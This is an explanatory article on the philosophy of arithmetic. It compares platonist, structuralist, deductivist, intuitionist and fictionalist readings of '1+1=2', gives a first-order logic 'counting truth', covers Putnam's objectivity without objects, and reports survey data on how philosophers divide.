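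As Clarke-Doane acknowledges, the weak point is the part about evolution. The danger of miscounting leopards would at most explain our beliefs about leopards, and the platonist needs a further step from leopards to numbers. Clarke-Doane thinks such a step is at least possible, perhaps because a theory with numbers in it is the best way to systematise the rest. But this may not satisfy Field. Topey (2020) observes in *Realism, reliability, and epistemic possibility* that there is no consensus about what would satisfactorily explain our reliability.

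Mark Balaguer answers by positing more objects. On his "full-blooded" platonism, all the mathematical objects that could exist do exist, so every consistent theory is true of some of them. Mathematicians then only have to be consistent to be right, and Field agrees that this would make their reliability intelligible. But someone who starts from x+0=Sx and derives 1+1=3 would also be describing real objects, different from ours. Critics doubt that we could refer to any particular objects among so many.

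### Other readings of the sentence

The difficulties with platonism have led many philosophers to reinterpret "1+1=2", or to deny that it is literally true.

| Position | What "1+1=2" says | Truth value |
|---|---|---|
| Platonism | Adding the number one to itself gives the number two, and these are abstract objects | True |
| Structuralism | In the natural-number structure, addition takes position 1 and itself to position 2 | True |
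| Deductivism | The sentence "1+1=2" follows from the axioms of arithmetic | True |
| Intuitionism | We can construct 1+1 and 2, and the results are the same | True |
| Fictionalism | What platonists take it to say | False, but correct within standard mathematics |

The main objection to platonism is Field's. The other positions each avoid it to some degree, but they have problems of their own.

Structuralists hold that being the number 2 is just having a certain place in a series: coming after 1, being half of 4, and so on. This fits Benacerraf's discovery that no fact about arithmetic determines which set 2 is. Benacerraf concluded in 1965 that numbers are not objects at all, because every object must have some properties besides its relations to other members of a structure. Structuralists such as Stewart Shapiro accept objects without such further properties, but these are objects of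 a rather strange kind. Positions in a structure, like platonic numbers, are not located in space, so it is hard to see how this version of structuralism helps with Field's challenge.

Other structuralists do without positions. They take "1+1=2" to be a claim about every structure in which the axioms of arithmetic hold, whatever it consists of. But there may be no such structure, because the axioms require infinitely many objects. If only finitely many objects existed, no structure would satisfy the axioms, so "In every structure that satisfies the axioms, 1+1=2" would be trivially true, and so would the same claim about 1+1=3. These structuralists therefore usually add that a suitable structure exists, or at least could exist.

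For deductivists, "1+1=2" is about sentences and what follows from them. They can apply Tarski's rules in the ordinary way and say that the claim is true because a derivation exists, so this is not quite the view that Benacerraf accused of leaving out reference. On this view, though, "Eleven is prime" isn't about eleven in the way that "Evelyn is prim" is about Evelyn.

The best objection to deductivism uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, both the sentence and its negation express falsehoods on the deductivist reading, though we would normally say that one of them is true. This is a serious problem for deductivism as a theory of arithmetic, but it does not affect 1+1=2.

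According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deductivism and the version of structuralism without positions agree on which sentences are true when the underlying logic is first-order. They still disagree about what those sentences mean. David Hilbert, who moved between the two views around 1900, said that one should be able to replace the points, lines and planes of geometry with tables, chairs and beer mugs.

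**Intuitionism.** The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer founded intuitionism in the early twentieth century. Traditional intuitionists believe that numbers exist, but that mathematicians make them. A statement about numbers is true if we can carry out a construction that verifies it. To verify 1+1=2, we construct 1, take one more step, and compare the result with 2. On this view, it is no great mystery how we know about numbers, because we make them ourselves.

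The usual objection is that intuitionists have to give up too much mathematics. They can't assume that every statement is either true or false, because we may have no construction that proves or refutes some statements. Putnam (1975), in *What Is Mathematical Truth?*, even said that Newton's law of gravitation is false on an intuitionist reading. This objection doesn't affect small sums, but another one does. We use arithmetic freely to reason about situations without any people, for example when we say that two moons would still have been one moon and another if nobody had ever lived. If numbers depended on mathematicians, that reasoning would look suspect. An intuitionist can answer that we are doing the construction now, so it makes no difference that the imagined situation has no people in it. That seems a fair answer, though it makes the dependence on minds look less important than it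 did at first.

**Fictionalism.** Fictionalists accept the platonist's reading of "1+1=2" but don't believe that numbers exist. They conclude that the sentence is false, or that it is neither true nor false if they think sentences with empty names have no truth value. Still, "1+1=2" is correct according to standard mathematics and "1+1=3" is not, much as Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street and not Oxford Street in the stories. Field, who raised the challenge about reliability, is the best-known fictionalist.

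Calling 1+1=2 false, as fictionalists do, sounds absurd, and there are also arguments against it. Mathematics has a far better record than philosophy. Mathematicians have good reason to accept their theorems, accepting a theorem seems to involve taking it to be true, and what they accept seems to be what the theorem literally says. If so, it would be odd to reject arithmetic because of a puzzle about abstract objects. Fictionalists usually reply that accepting a theorem only means treating it as correct within mathematics. They also have to explain why falsehoods should be so useful to scientists, who use mathematics constantly.

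The philosopher Mary Leng defends a view of this kind, on which to be true "mathematically" is just to be an axiom, or a consequence of axioms, of a coherent theory. Katz (2020), in *Logic/syntax versus arithmetic*, quotes a reply by Timothy Chow, who doesn't see why someone suspicious of numbers should be comfortable with axioms and logical consequence, since those are abstract too. Deductivists face the same question. The five-line derivation can be written in ink, but most sums follow from the axioms without anyone having written out a derivation.

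### The counting truth

It would be alarming if fictionalists were also unsure how many people get on a bus when one gets on and then another does. They aren't, because they distinguish "1+1=2" from this:

If there is exactly one F and exactly one G, and nothing is both, there are exactly two things that are F or G.

The words "one" and "two" appear here, but not as names. As Benacerraf mentions in passing, logicians can replace a phrase like "at least three" with "there is", variables and the identity sign. They can do the same for "exactly one" and "exactly two". In the following table, ∃x means "there is something, x, such that", ∀y means "everything, y, is such that", and ↔ means "exactly when". The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not".

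| In English | In logic |
|---|---|
| There is exactly one F | ∃x∀y(Fy ↔ y=x) |
| There is exactly one G | ∃x∀y(Gy ↔ y=x) |
| Nothing is both F and G | ¬∃x(Fx ∧ Gx) |
| Exactly two things are F or G | ∃x∃y(x≠y ∧ ∀z((Fz ∨ Gz) ↔ (z=x ∨ z=y))) |

Writing → for "if … then", the whole counting truth is:

(∃x∀y(Fy ↔ y=x) ∧ ∃x∀y(Gy ↔ y=x) ∧ ¬∃x(Fx ∧ Gx)) → ∃x∃y(x≠y ∧ ∀z((Fz ∨ Gz) ↔ (z=x ∨ z=y)))

1+1=2 has a counterpart in first-order logic: if exactly one thing is F, exactly one thing is G, and nothing is both, then exactly two things are F or G. Written with quantifiers and identity, this statement contains no numerals and no plus sign. We can prove it in the same way as theorem 54.43 of *Principia Mathematica*, but without classes. The only F and the only G must be different things, because nothing is both.

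The variables can stand for any objects, such as passengers. Since the proof uses only logic, the conclusion holds in every interpretation, including one whose domain contains no numbers, sets or other abstract objects. A fictionalist therefore has no reason to reject it. Intuitionists can accept it too, because no step relies on the law that either a statement or its negation is true.

The counting truth also explains how a fictionalist can safely use a sentence that they consider false. If they reason from "one passenger and another" to "two passengers" by way of 1+1=2, they arrive at something that they could have reached by logic alone. (It is far harder to show this for the mathematics in physics.)

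If the counting truth is so secure, one might wonder why we don't simply say that it is what "1+1=2" means. In 1903, Russell did propose something close to this, reading "1+1=2" as a general claim about any x and y that differ from each other. But there are important differences between the sentence and the counting truth:

- "1+1=2", taken at face value, implies that there is something which, added to itself, gives 2. The counting truth doesn't imply that there are any numbers.
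- Each sum needs its own counting truth, and they quickly become unwieldy. For 1,000+1,000=2,000, the last line of the table would begin with two thousand variables.
- The law x+y=y+x covers all numbers at once. No single sentence built like the counting truth does that, so we would need infinitely many.
- If only one thing existed, the counting version of 1+1=3 would be true as well, because there could never be one F and a separate G. To explain what is wrong with it, we have to say that it fails in other possible cases, whereas the version for 1+1=2 never fails.

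So the counting truth can't replace arithmetic, at least not in this simple form. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers who believe in numbers hold that 2+2=4 is true because, for example, a pair and a separate pair make four things. On this view, facts about numbers depend on more basic facts about ordinary things. If its defenders can explain how this dependence works, the view would also supply the step from leopards to numbers that Field's challenge seems to require.

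### Objectivity without objects

The counting truth is not about any special objects, but it does not depend on anyone's opinion. Putnam thought that mathematics as a whole might be like this.

Putnam adopted Kreisel's dictum, which holds that the objectivity of mathematics matters more than the existence of mathematical objects. In 1975 he defined realism about a subject as the view that its sentences are true or false and that something external makes them so. Under this definition, what makes them true or false doesn't have to be a collection of objects.

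Putnam (1967), in *Mathematics without Foundations*, argued that we can describe the same mathematical facts in two ways, much as physicists can describe an electron either as a wave or as a particle. We can say that numbers exist and have certain properties, or we can talk only about what is possible and what follows from what. In the second way of talking, "numbers exist" means that an endless series like 0, 1, 2 and so on is possible, and that certain things would necessarily be true of any such series.

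On Putnam's second description, "1+1=2" is about what would hold in any endless row of things. Suppose there were an endless row of lamp posts, labelled 0, 1, 2 and so on from the near end, and adding 1 meant moving one post along. Starting at post 1 and adding 1 would bring us to post 2, and the same would hold for a row of trees. It doesn't matter whether any such row exists. This also answers Benacerraf's question of how numbers could have only structural properties, because each fact about numbers is just a fact about any such row.

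Putnam thought that either description could help people who were puzzled by the other, and he did not claim that the second was correct. He thought platonism had seemed to be the central issue because philosophers paid too much attention to the first description.

Truth-value realism is the view that every mathematical statement has an objective truth value. It neither implies platonism nor follows from it. If nothing settles exactly which objects we are talking about, numbers could exist and some statements about them could still lack a definite truth value. Mathematical statements could also have definite truth values even if there were no numbers, as on Putnam's second description. Some philosophers who deny that abstract objects exist still accept that "There are prime numbers between 10 and 20" is true. To avoid contradiction, they take the sentence to mean one thing in a mathematics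 lesson and another in a debate about what exists.

Doing without objects may not get rid of Field's challenge. Clarke-Doane argues that the challenge comes from the claim that mathematical truths are independent of us, not from objects. Philosophers raise the same problem about morality and logic, which involve no peculiar objects. If 1+1=2 is a fact about all possible rows of lamp posts, we can still ask how our beliefs come to match that fact. This seems right, but the question is now easier for small sums. We have to explain why we are good at simple logic, which everyone who gives arguments has to assume anyway, but not how we have access to the number two. For claims about infinite structures, we also have to know that such a structure is possible, which we can't learn by counting lamp posts.

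Bueno (2018), in *Putnam's indispensability argument revisited, reassessed, revived*, shares Putnam's aim of keeping mathematics objective without positing mathematical objects, but argues that Putnam's way of doing this fails and proposes another.

### What philosophers believe

The largest survey of philosophers' opinions, reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023), suggests that they are fairly evenly divided on this question. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take it online in October and November 2020, and 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it. Those invited worked in philosophy departments in six mainly English-speaking countries, or elsewhere if they had published in English.

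One question was "Abstract objects: Platonism or nominalism?" Nominalism is the view that there are no abstract objects. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the answers of the 1,639 people who neither skipped the question nor said that they knew too little about it:

| Answer | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Platonism | 38.4% |
| Nominalism | 41.9% |

About a fifth of respondents gave some other answer. The question didn't mention numbers, and philosophers also count properties and propositions as candidates for abstract objects, so the figures are only a rough guide to opinions about arithmetic. Most respondents weren't specialists in the philosophy of mathematics, which about 50 listed among their areas.

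Respondents agreed even less on a more specific question about the foundations of mathematics. Of the 600 people who answered it, 21 per cent favoured structuralism, 15 per cent constructivism or intuitionism, 15 per cent a set-theoretic foundation, 12 per cent logicism and 6 per cent formalism. They could pick more than one option, and many gave an answer that wasn't on the list. Another 522 people skipped the question or said that they weren't familiar enough with it.

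These disagreements are about what mathematics describes, so we can't infer from them how many philosophers would call "1+1=2" true. A nominalist who agrees with Putnam would call it true and one who agrees with Field would call it literally false, but both would expect one passenger and another to make two.
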